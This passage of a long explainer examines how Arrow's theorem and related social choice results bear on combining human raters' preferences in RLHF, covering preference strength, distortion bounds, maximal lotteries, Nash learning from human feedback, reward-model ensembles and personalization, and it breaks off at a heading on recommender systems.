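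Cycles can be rare even when preferences are not single-peaked. Jokes have no obvious common line along which to order them, yet very few of the Jester triples formed cycles. Cycles are more likely for prompts where raters fall into groups of similar size that each care most about a different trait, because neither a common line nor a shared sense of quality would then prevent them.

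## Does it help to ask raters how strongly they prefer something?

A majority cycle would often be easy to settle if we knew how much each rater cared. In Condorcet's example, if rater 1 strongly prefers A and the other two barely care which option wins, A is the obvious choice. Rankings leave this information out. Adding it avoids Arrow's impossibility, but only if we can compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

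Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences. Economists use *utility* to mean a number that measures how good an option is for a person. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view that even with perfect measurements, we would not know how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's opposite preference. He saw no use for such measurements, so he allowed only rankings.

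### Utilities on private scales

In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing each person's ranking with a list of utilities, one for each option. The meaning of these numbers depends on which changes to them an aggregation rule must ignore. In Arrow's setting, only the order of each person's numbers matters, so the rule must treat (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) alike.

Alternatively, the gaps between a person's numbers might matter too, but each person might have a private scale with its own zero and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The rule could then use the fact that someone prefers A to B twice as strongly as B to C. But it would have to ignore a change in any one person's scale, which rules out adding up utilities:

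| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sum | 12 | 9 |
| Person 2, with all numbers tripled | 6 | 15 |
| New sum | 16 | 19 |

Tripling person 2's numbers changes nothing about what person 2 wants, yet the sum now favours B.

Sen proved that no rule can satisfy Arrow's conditions when each person's utilities are on a private scale. If each person orders A and B the same way in two sets of utilities, we can rescale each person's numbers in the first set so that A and B have the same values as in the second. For example, subtracting 4 from person 1's numbers and dividing by 6 turns 10 and 4 into 1 and 0. Because the scales are private, this rescaling must not affect the collective ranking. Independence, restated for utilities, makes the collective order of A and B depend only on the utilities of A and B, so that order must be the same in both sets. It therefore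 depends only on how each person orders A and B, and Arrow's theorem applies.

On a private scale, the gap between A and B is large or small only relative to another gap, such as the one between A and C. Independence prevents the rule from using that other gap when it ranks A against B.

The impossibility disappears if people's utilities are comparable. If one unit is worth the same to everybody, a rule can add up the utilities, as classical utilitarians recommend. If the levels are comparable, a rule can rank options by how well off the worst-off person would be, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A rough comparison can be enough. In the example above, A has the higher sum as long as one of person 2's units is worth less than two of person 1's.

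Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to justify adding up utilities. It shows that if a group's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not determine the weights, and choosing them requires deciding how to compare one person's utility with another's.

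### Grading the options

Raters can also grade each option, in words from "excellent" to "terrible" or with marks out of ten. Grades contain more information than a ranking, because a rater who ranks A above B may think B is good or terrible, and a ranking doesn't record which. But grades don't necessarily measure how strongly a rater prefers one option to another, since the step from "good" to "excellent" can be larger or smaller than the step from "poor" to "good".

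*Median grading* ranks options by their median grade, the middle one when all the raters' grades for an option are in order. In the table below, the three raters have the same rankings as in Condorcet's example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Median | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The majority preferences still form a cycle, but the medians rank the options B, C, A. With an odd number of raters, at least three, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades:

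- *Unrestricted domain*: every possible set of grades has a median.
- *Social ordering*: the grades have a fixed order, so ranking options by their medians cannot produce a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: suppose every rater grades A above B. More than half the raters give B at least its median grade, so more than half give A a higher grade than that, and A's median is higher.
- *Independence*: the order of A and B must depend only on the grades for A and B. It does, because an option's median depends only on its own grades.
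- *Non-dictatorship*: if one rater gives A 8 and B 3 while everyone else gives A 3 and B 8, B has the higher median.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input, so this does not contradict it. Arrow acknowledged this limit in a 2012 interview, saying that having voters call each option good, very good or bad instead of ranking them "changes the nature of voting."

But grades from different raters must mean roughly the same thing. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a refinement of median grading called *majority judgment*, insist that voters must share a "common language" of grades. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that without one, the ranking can change even when nobody's opinions do. Suppose rater 3 has the same opinions as before but marks more generously, giving 8 to A, 7 to B and 10 to C. The medians for A, B and C become 8, 7 and 5, so the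 ranking changes from B, C, A to A, B, C.

The ranking should perhaps change if rater 3 has a higher opinion of the options, but not if rater 3 only marks by a different standard. When raters may have any standards, nobody can tell from the grades which is the case. A rule that ignores differences in standards can then use only the order of each rater's grades, and Morreau proved that an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's then holds.

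The example also shows that grading does not prevent manipulation. B, the original winner, is rater 3's last choice, so rater 3 gains by inflating the grade of another option.

### What choices reveal about strength

RLHF usually asks raters only which response is better, but noisy choices can still show how strongly a rater prefers it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater chooses the better response 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 4. A developer who could collect many independent answers to the same question from one rater could work out the gap from the percentage. This wouldn't work with a rater who never made a mistake, because they would choose the better response every time, however small the gap.

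This method assumes that noise in raters' choices indicates the strength of their preferences in the same way for everyone. If it doesn't, a careful rater who chooses consistently will seem to have stronger preferences than a careless one. Xing shows that limited attention is harmless if it is the same everywhere, because it only rescales the rewards. When attention varies, the Bradley–Terry model can treat a difference that raters overlooked as one they did not care about.

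In practice a rater rarely answers the same question twice, and developers pool the answers of many raters. Pooling can hide strength completely. Suppose one third of raters prefer A to B by 4 units and two thirds prefer B to A by 1.05:

| Raters | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 4 | 98.2% |
| Two thirds | −1.05 | 25.9% |
| Average | 0.63 | 50.0% |

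The reward model would score A and B equally, although A is better by about 0.63 on average. If we swap A and B throughout the example, B is better by about 0.63, but the votes still split evenly. They would also split evenly if every rater were indifferent. We could not distinguish these three populations using one answer per rater, even with a billion raters.

Information about preference strength is lost because the logistic curve flattens. Doubling the gap from 4 to 8 raises the chance of choosing A only from 98.2% to 99.97%, so a very strong preference counts barely more than a strong one in the pooled result. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises whenever the curve connecting utility gaps to choices is not a straight line. Removing the noise would not help, because B would then win two thirds of the comparisons even though A has the higher average utility.

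### How much average utility can a rule lose?

*Distortion* measures how bad such mistakes can get. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a rule achieves from limited information. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means the rule might achieve only half of what was possible. Dai and Fleisig recommended this approach for RLHF in 2024, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang worked out the mathematics in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025).

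They assume that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Without a fixed zero, the ratio would have no meaning, and without an upper limit, one rater could outweigh everyone else. Raters don't have to use the whole range, so someone who gets almost nothing from any response has little influence. This normalization makes utilities comparable between raters, which Arrow rejected, because a utility of 0.5 is worth the same no matter who has it.

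A rater with utilities u(A) and u(B) chooses A with probability

σ(η × (u(A) − u(B)))

where η sets how reliably raters choose the response they prefer. A larger η means less noise. Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each rater makes one comparison and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. For Bradley–Terry reward learning followed by choosing the highest-reward response, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this expression, and at least about η when η is large.

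| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit for any rule | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower limit comes from a population whose votes give no information about which response is best. Let η be 5. About 2.47% of raters get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response, while the rest get 0 from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so the two responses in any pair are equally likely to win a vote. A's average utility is 0.0247 and the others' is 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53. But a rule can only guess from these votes which response is A, and with many responses it will almost certainly guess wrong.

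The formula measures how far the logistic curve is from a straight line. It divides the curve's slope at zero, where weak preferences have their effect, by its average slope up to the largest possible gap. A maximal lottery loses at most this factor. The upper limit for Bradley–Terry contains the factor twice because the proof compares the Borda winner with an average response and then the average response with the best one.

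These guarantees depend on noise in raters' choices. If raters never made mistakes, the Borda count would have unlimited distortion, and the distortion of any rule that picks a winner without chance would grow at least as fast as the square of the number of responses. Plurality would do best among such rules, although few voting theorists recommend it. Gölz and colleagues see this as a weakness of the traditional way of measuring distortion.

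### When the policy must stay close to the starting model

The limits in the table assume that training can move the policy anywhere. RLHF penalises large moves, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with η. A numerical version of their example has 10,000 raters, three responses and an η of 10:

| Response | Utility to 9,998 raters | Utility to the other 2 | Average utility | Share of comparisons won against C |
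|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0223% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0245% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

If almost every comparison in the data involves C, the reward model ranks B above A, because B does slightly better against C. This would not matter if the policy could choose C. But if the starting model almost never produces C, and the penalty keeps the policy from learning to produce it, the policy must choose between A and B. It picks B, whose average utility is about 500 times lower than A's.

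This happens only if C is very common in the comparison data but very rare in the starting model's output. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be. If the comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting model's responses, this method's distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible rate apart from a constant factor. Developers often use the starting model to generate the responses that raters compare, so the exponential result is mainly a warning against reusing comparison data from a different model.

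Real preferences may also be less extreme than these examples. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. A method based on maximal lotteries that treated everyone alike gave an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. The study used the ratings as utilities, which assumes that different people's ratings are comparable. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among the responses a chatbot could give.

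### Asking each rater a second question

More comparisons per rater do not help if developers pool them all. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit still holds for every rule under which a response that loses to all the others gets at most an equal share of the probability. Both the Borda count and maximal lotteries have this property. A method could do better by looking at which answers came from the same person. In the population with η = 5, the raters who love A would choose it repeatedly, so the method could identify A.

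Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study how much such a method could learn. They assume that:

- Each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features.
- Each rater's weights, seen as a vector, have length 1.
- The developer can find two responses that differ in any chosen direction, such as more detail and slightly less friendliness.
- Raters always choose the response they prefer, although the results for two or more comparisons extend to Bradley–Terry noise.

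Under these assumptions, the developer can find the response with the highest average utility from one comparison per rater. For each comparison, the developer subtracts the rejected response's features from the chosen one's. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly, the average of these differences across raters is proportional to the raters' average weights, which determine every response's average utility.

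The assumption about length reconciles this result with the lower limit of Gölz and colleagues. It gives every rater preferences of the same overall size, which excludes a population where a few people care a great deal and the rest hardly at all. If one rater's weights were ten times another's, the two would give the same answers and the method would count them equally. The method therefore assumes that strength of preference is comparable between people, and this cannot be checked from their answers.

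One comparison per rater also cannot show how unequally a response treats people. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to every rater and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid inequality would choose the first.

Asking each rater a second question can distinguish populations that give the same results when each rater answers only one. Suppose that in one population, half the raters like detail, half dislike it equally strongly, and nobody cares about friendliness. In a second population, raters are divided in the same way over friendliness, and nobody cares about detail. Both populations split evenly on any comparison between responses that differ in both features. But suppose each rater compares two pairs, one in which response W is more detailed and friendlier than X, and one in which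 Y is more detailed but less friendly than Z. Everyone who chooses W also chooses Y in the first population, but chooses Z in the second.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater reveal the whole distribution of weights, given enough raters. This takes more data than estimating the average weights. The developer must also know which two comparisons came from the same rater, and preference datasets often omit this information.

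A single question about strength can also distinguish the two populations. Suppose raters also report whether their preference is strong, and everyone calls a preference strong when the utility gap exceeds the same threshold. If two responses differ greatly in detail but not in friendliness, half of the first population will strongly prefer the more detailed response, while nobody in the second will strongly prefer either. Ge and colleagues prove that one such answer per rater reveals the full distribution for almost any threshold. Many preference datasets already label preferences as strong or weak, but the proof assumes a shared threshold, and Morreau showed that such a common standard could be missing.

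### Best-of-three choices and response times

Another approach is to show each rater three responses and ask for the best. Two raters with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B produce the same pairwise vote totals as two with A, B, C and C, B, A. Asking for the best response distinguishes the two cases, because nobody chooses A in the first and one rater does in the second.

Halpern and colleagues report a general result of this kind by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and three colleagues. In their model, each rater has hidden utilities. Under certain conditions on how these utilities vary across the population, best-of-three choices reveal essentially everything about their distribution, but pairwise choices do not. However, raters must read three responses to make each choice.

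Federico Echenique and colleagues have shown that the time a rater takes to choose can carry information about the strength of a preference that the choice itself does not, and measuring it requires no extra question. If people answer faster when they care more, then in the example that split 50–50, the third of raters who strongly prefer A would tend to answer quickly and the others slowly. That could show that A has the higher average utility. But the inference depends on a model that links time to strength, and response times may also vary because the responses are long, the rater reads slowly, or a paid rater is in a hurry.

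### Which rating scales need a common standard?

Every method that adds up or compares strengths across people needs something to be the same for all of them:

| What raters provide | What must be the same for everyone |
|---|---|
| Stars, marks out of ten or positions on a slider | The standard for each mark |
| "Strongly prefer" or "slightly prefer" | How large a gap counts as strong |
| Noisy choices | The amount of noise for a given utility gap |
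| Several choices, under the model of Ge and colleagues | The overall size of people's preferences |
| Response times | How quickly people answer for a given utility gap |

Marks are easiest to compare between raters when they describe something raters can check. Two people can agree that a mark of 2 means "contains a serious factual error" even if one of them is much more annoyed by errors. Comparison is hardest when raters report how much they like a response, because nothing outside the rater fixes what a 7 means. Using numbers instead of words, or a finer scale, does not help. A slider from 0 to 100 records small differences in one person's opinion, but not whether one person's 70 equals another's.

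Developers can try to correct for different standards by rescaling each rater's marks to run from 0 to 1. This works well for rater 3, whose stricter marks for A, B and C become 0.4, 0 and 1, close to the 0.33, 0 and 1 that the generous marks become. But a rater who finds all the responses about equally good now has as much influence as one who finds some of them appalling. The order of two responses can also depend on a third, as in the earlier example that used this scale.

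## Can a system act on raters' preferences without a single ranking?

A chatbot only has to choose a response, which it can do without ranking all the others. It might give each of several responses a fixed share of the time, or give different responses to different people. Neither approach requires a common scale for the strength of people's preferences or produces the collective ranking that Arrow's theorem is about.

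### A lottery that nothing beats

Suppose 20 raters rank three responses:

| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

Of 20 raters, 12 prefer response A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 14 prefer C to A. If the chatbot always gives the same response, at least 12 raters will prefer a particular alternative.

The *margin* of one response over another is the share of raters who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. The *margin matrix* lists the margins for every pair:

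| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |

Consider a game in which two players each choose a lottery, meaning a probability for each response. Each player's response is then drawn at random from their lottery, and the first player wins the margin of their response over the second player's. A *maximal lottery* is one that never loses on average, whatever lottery the opponent chooses. Because the game treats both players alike, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that each can guarantee an average of at least zero. A maximal lottery therefore always exists, and a computer can find one quickly by linear programming.

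In this case the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1/3, B 4/9 and C 2/9. Its average margins against the three responses are:

- against A: 4/9 × (−0.2) + 2/9 × 0.4 = 0
- against B: 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/9 × (−0.3) = 0
- against C: 1/3 × (−0.4) + 4/9 × 0.3 = 0

No single response beats the lottery, so no mixture of them can either.

When three options form a cycle, the lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. It picks A more often than C, even though C has 21 Borda points and A only 18. C's only role is to keep A from beating the lottery, and C beats A by so much that a small probability is enough.

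### What the lottery satisfies

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it every time, because any other lottery would lose to it. Maximal lotteries also have two kinds of consistency, which Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, define as follows:

- *Population-consistency*: if two separate groups of raters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group may choose it too. This holds because the combined margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that never loses in either group never loses in both together.
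- *Composition-consistency*: adding variants of one option, which every rater ranks next to each other, does not change the probabilities of the other options. The variants share the original's probability in the proportions they would get if they were the only options.

Suppose the model writes B in two versions, and most raters prefer the first. A and C keep their probabilities of 1/3 and 2/9, the first version of B gets 4/9, and the second gets 0. An ordinary reward model, by contrast, can change its ranking when the data contain copies.

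Population-consistency is a traditional argument for the Borda count, which does not always choose the Condorcet winner. No rule that chooses winners without using chance can both satisfy population-consistency and always choose the Condorcet winner. Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that, under mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with both population-consistency and composition-consistency.

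### The version of independence that holds

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) and *Jackpot!*, by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, both recommend maximal lotteries and state that they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. The claim comes from a theorem about collective preferences between lotteries in Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017). Their version of independence applies to any subset of the options. If each rater's preferences between lotteries over that subset are the same in two profiles, the collective preferences between those lotteries must also be the same in both.

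They prove that only one rule treats all raters alike and meets both this condition and a version of unanimity. It prefers one lottery to another if the first has a positive average margin over the second, and the maximal lottery is the one it never ranks below another. Its preferences between A, B and C themselves form the majority cycle, so they are not transitive, and the rule fails Arrow's social ordering condition, as pairwise majority does. Its advantage over pairwise majority is that there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats.

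This independence applies to comparisons, not to the probabilities in the winning lottery. Suppose the one rater who ranks the responses C, B, A moves C from first place to last. The margin of B over C rises to 0.4 and the margin of C over A falls to 0.3, so the maximal lottery becomes A 4/9, B 1/3 and C 2/9. A is now more likely than B, although every rater orders A and B as before. Removing an option can also change the lottery. If C were unavailable, the lottery would always select A, which beats B by 12 to 8. Only removing an option with zero probability is sure to leave the lottery unchanged.

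The theorem also assumes that a rater prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the response they like better. Someone who ranks the responses A, B, C must then prefer a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to B for certain, even if B is nearly as good as A and C is terrible. Like rankings, this comparison ignores how strongly the rater prefers one response to another.

### Training a policy that no other policy beats

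*Nash learning from human feedback*, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it in two steps. The developer first fits a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first. It can represent a cycle, because it doesn't have to give each response a score. The developer then looks for the policy π that solves

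max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random rater prefers π's response to π′'s, averaged over prompts. Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee more than one half. The solution guarantees exactly that. It is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by switching to another policy.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, for a single prompt, this solution is the maximal lottery. This is because a response's chance of winning is one half plus half its margin, so the two games have the same best strategies. The result still holds if indifferent raters choose at random.

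In practice, each policy also pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues give the new objective, which in the notation used earlier for RLHF is

P(π ≻ π′) − β × (π's distance from the starting model) + β × (π′'s distance from the starting model)

The penalty makes the solution unique but moves it away from the maximal lottery. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the starting model gives A 1% of the time and B 99%. A's chance of beating any mixture of the two is 0.1 higher than B's, so the solution multiplies the starting odds of A by e^(0.1/β). If β is 0.01, A's probability rises to 99.6%. If β is 0.1, it rises only to 2.7%, so the policy still gives B, the less popular response, about 97% of the time.

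### How self-play finds the solution

A developer cannot test a policy against every possible opponent, so the policy plays against itself. It writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is its average chance of being preferred to the others. Reinforcement learning makes the high-reward responses more likely, and the process repeats with the updated policy.

This reward is a Borda score whose opponents come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. The difference matters in the first colour profile, where three raters rank the colours B, R, G and two rank them R, G, B. R has a higher average win rate than B only while G makes up more than 20% of the responses. G has the lowest win rate, so training makes it rarer, and B, the Condorcet winner, eventually overtakes R.

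When there is a cycle, the policy may never settle. In the example with 20 raters, a policy that mostly gives A will learn to give C, then B, then A again. The theory therefore relies on the average of the policies from all rounds, which approaches the equilibrium if each update is exact (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*). For the game with a penalty, the DeepMind researchers proved that the latest policy also approaches the equilibrium.

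### What happened in experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. They simulated populations of raters and drew 2,048 comparisons from each. One copy learned by ordinary RLHF and another by self-play.

| Simulated raters | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three prefer B to R, two prefer R to B | Nearly always B | Nearly always B |
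| Three rank B, R, G; two rank R, G, B | Nearly always R | Nearly always B |
| A three-way cycle | Always G | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory. In the cycle, all three colours should have the same reward, so RLHF's choice of green was arbitrary. But the experiment had only one task with three possible answers, and the self-play method looked up each majority's size in the data instead of learning to predict it. The researchers also turned off the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The experiment shows that self-play can find a maximal lottery when the preferences are known, but not that it can do so for open-ended conversation.

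Evidence from more realistic tasks is encouraging but says little about cycles. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that an early Nash method won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained by RLHF to summarise text. Tsai and colleagues tested a practical version of a method called Direct Nash Optimization on two small models. The table gives their win rates against OpenAI's GPT-4o, adjusted for the length of the answers:

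| Model | Before training | Direct preference optimization on fixed data | Direct Nash Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o judged the answers, supplied the ratings used in training, and wrote an example answer for every prompt, so some of the gain may come from imitating the kind of answer GPT-4o rates highly. The answers also became much longer (Mistral's average grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506), and the adjustment for length may be imperfect. Each result comes from a single training run in 2024.

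More importantly for this question, these runs did not combine different people's preferences. For each prompt, GPT-4o scored all the candidate answers from 0 to 6, and preferences based on scores from one scale cannot form a cycle. The practical method also keeps one policy instead of averaging those from every round, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's guarantees do not apply to it. Their results support training a model repeatedly on its own rated answers, which may help whether or not the target is a Nash equilibrium.

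### When does the solution mix responses?

Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty and with no tied majorities, the solution always gives the same response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. A policy that always gave a response other than a Condorcet winner would lose to some other response. If there is a Condorcet winner, any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to one that always gives the winner.

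A mixture must contain at least three responses. With only two, one would beat the other, and a policy that always gave the stronger one would beat the mixture. Every response in the mixture belongs to the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it, but the mixture may leave out some members of this group. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the solution gives three of four responses a third of the time each and never gives the fourth, although two thirds of raters prefer the fourth to one of the three.

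They present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, which ordinary RLHF tends to suppress when training pushes the policy towards one high-reward response. But the theorem also implies that this protection is limited. If 51% of raters prefer A to B and there are no other options, the solution always gives A and never B, which the other 49% prefer. It mixes responses only if no response beats all the others, and it is unclear how often that happens with real preferences.

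Even when the policy mixes responses, the proportions do not match the raters' first choices. In the example with 20 raters, 30% put A first, 35% put B first and 35% put C first, while the lottery's probabilities are about 33%, 44% and 22%. Random dictatorship suits a developer who wants each group's favourite to appear in proportion to the group's size.

### Why no method has lower worst-case distortion

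A better argument for maximal lotteries is that they have the lowest possible distortion. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a rule achieves. Gölz and colleagues proved this for the setting described earlier, in which raters' utilities lie between 0 and 1, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with reliability η, and each rater makes one comparison.

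The proof that the lottery achieves this is short. Let X be the response with the highest average utility, and let L be a response drawn from the lottery. A rater chooses L over X with probability σ(η × (u(L) − u(X))). This curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is η/4, and its average slope from there to the largest possible gap is s = σ(η) − ½. It follows that

P(the rater chooses L) − ½ ≤ (η/4) × u(L) − s × u(X)

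A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with X, so the left side is at least zero on average. The average utility of X is therefore at most (η/4)/s times the lottery's. This factor matches the lower limit given earlier for any rule, which is 2.53 when η is 5.

Halpern and colleagues report that the guarantee still holds when the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model, if it is compared with the best policy that moves no further from that model. This is an advantage over ordinary RLHF, which can lose exponentially more as η grows. But the guarantee assumes that the developer knows how raters divide on every pair of responses. If the data contain few direct comparisons of A with B, a preference model has to extrapolate, just as a reward model does. A distortion of 2.53 is also not very reassuring, since it allows the lottery to lose about 60% of the achievable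 average.

### Near-duplicates and answers by chance

Maximal lotteries are robust to exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change them, however close the copies are. For example, suppose 501 of 1,001 raters prefer A to B, so the lottery always gives A. The model then writes A′, a slight rewording of A:

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 501 to 500 |
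| B against A′ | 501 to 500 |
| A′ against A | 506 to 495 |

Only one rater places B between the two versions of A, but this creates a cycle, raising B's probability from zero to 11/13, or about 85%. The raters are almost evenly divided on every pair, so the change barely affects how often they get a response they prefer. It could still matter to a developer, because the chatbot now usually gives a different answer for no good reason.

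A more obvious objection is that two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. Whether this is acceptable depends on the question. Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing a US president by lottery would be highly controversial, but see less of a problem when a group makes the same small decision repeatedly, such as where to have lunch. Over many draws, each option comes up about as often as its probability in the lottery predicts. They also point out that maximal lotteries use chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, while random dictatorship uses it in almost every election.

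By this standard, a chatbot could reasonably vary its suggestions for a poem, but varying its advice on whether someone qualifies for a benefit would be much worse, since a person who asks once does not receive the average answer. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, but developers can undo the lottery by turning the randomness down. If the chatbot in the example with 20 raters always gave its most likely response, it would always give B, although 12 raters prefer A. Tsai and colleagues tested their models with almost no randomness, so their tests could not have detected a mixture.

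### Several reward models

Instead of mixing responses, a developer can train several reward models that represent different preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes fitting a small *ensemble*, a set of reward models with a weight for each. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it.

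In the example with 20 raters, four reward functions with the raters' rankings and weights of 30%, 35%, 30% and 5% would match every pair exactly. Three are nearly enough:

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 28.3% |
| B, C, A | 38.3% |
| C, A, B | 33.3% |

These predict that 61.7% of raters prefer A to B, 66.7% prefer B to C and 71.7% prefer C to A. The true figures are 60%, 65% and 70%. A single reward function could not reproduce all three majorities, because they form a cycle.

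The method does not require the developer to sort raters into groups first, but its reward functions may not represent any actual raters. For example, raters might be evenly divided between the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B. An ensemble with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A would then be perfectly calibrated, but one of its two reward functions puts A first, which no rater does.

The developer must also decide how to use the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues list several possibilities, including showing users several responses, writing a statement that combines them, letting users choose the reward function closest to their own views, and drawing a reward function at random. Drawing at random preserves variety, which could help with creative writing, where trained models tend to repeat a few answers. But it is random dictatorship among reward functions, so it can miss good compromises. If the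 system must give everyone the same response, someone still has to combine the reward functions, and Arrow's theorem applies if the method uses only their rankings.

### One model for each group or person

A more common approach is to divide raters into groups, by demographics or by how they answer, and train a reward model for each group. This reduces disagreement among the raters for each model but doesn't remove it. Three members of the same group can still have Condorcet's three rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies within the group as it does to the whole population. A rater's demographic group may also be a poor guide to what that rater wants.

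Smaller groups of raters disagree less but also provide less data. To manage this tradeoff, Park and colleagues propose sharing part of the reward model. All raters' comparisons train a common representation, which turns each response into a short list of numbers, and each person has their own weights for those numbers. If the list has ten numbers, the developer needs to estimate only ten weights per person instead of a whole reward model. Where even this requires too much data, they group people with similar preferences and learn one set of weights for each group. The shared representation works only if it captures what people care about. If it leaves out humour, for example, no weights can represent a preference for funny answers.

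Giving each person a separate model is the most complete way around Arrow's theorem, because it removes the need for a collective choice as long as each answer affects only the person who asked for it. A user who wants short answers can have them without making anyone else's shorter.

The main objection to personalization is that people may not benefit from always getting what they prefer. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite proposals to limit it. A model might safely learn that someone likes bullet points, but it should not learn to leave out evidence against their political views. A developer who sets such a limit for everyone is again making a collective choice.

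### Decisions that must be the same for everyone

Personalization also fails when an answer affects people other than the user. If someone wants instructions for making a weapon, their personal reward model would favour providing the instructions, but the potential victims have a stronger claim to decide. Letting users choose from an ensemble of reward functions has the same problem, since they could pick the most permissive one.

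Lotteries are even less suitable for refusals. If a chatbot refused a dangerous request two thirds of the time, a user who asked ten times would have a 98% chance of getting at least one answer. A refusal protects people only if the system refuses consistently, so developers need one rule for all users.

These decisions may be easier to combine than most. If the only options are answering and refusing, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. If a partial answer is also possible, the three options run from strict to permissive, so most raters' preferences will probably be single-peaked, which makes a cycle unlikely. Some raters may like partial answers least, perhaps because they think a vague warning is worse than either refusing or answering fully, but a cycle with large majorities would need many such raters.

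## Does the theorem limit leaderboards, search engines and recommender systems?

Arrow's theorem applies to any procedure that merges rankings, even if no person supplied them. Recommender systems, search engines and leaderboards all merge rankings or ratings, and each gives something up:

| System | In place of raters | Options | What it usually gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender system | Other users | Items the user has not tried | Ignoring differences between users' rating scales |
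| Metasearch engine | Search engines | Web pages | Independence |
| Leaderboard based on votes | Visitors to a website | AI models | Independence |
| Leaderboard based on average rank | Benchmark tasks | AI models | Independence |
| Leaderboard based on average score | Benchmark tasks | AI models | Ignoring differences between tasks' scoring scales |

### Recommending films from other people's ratings

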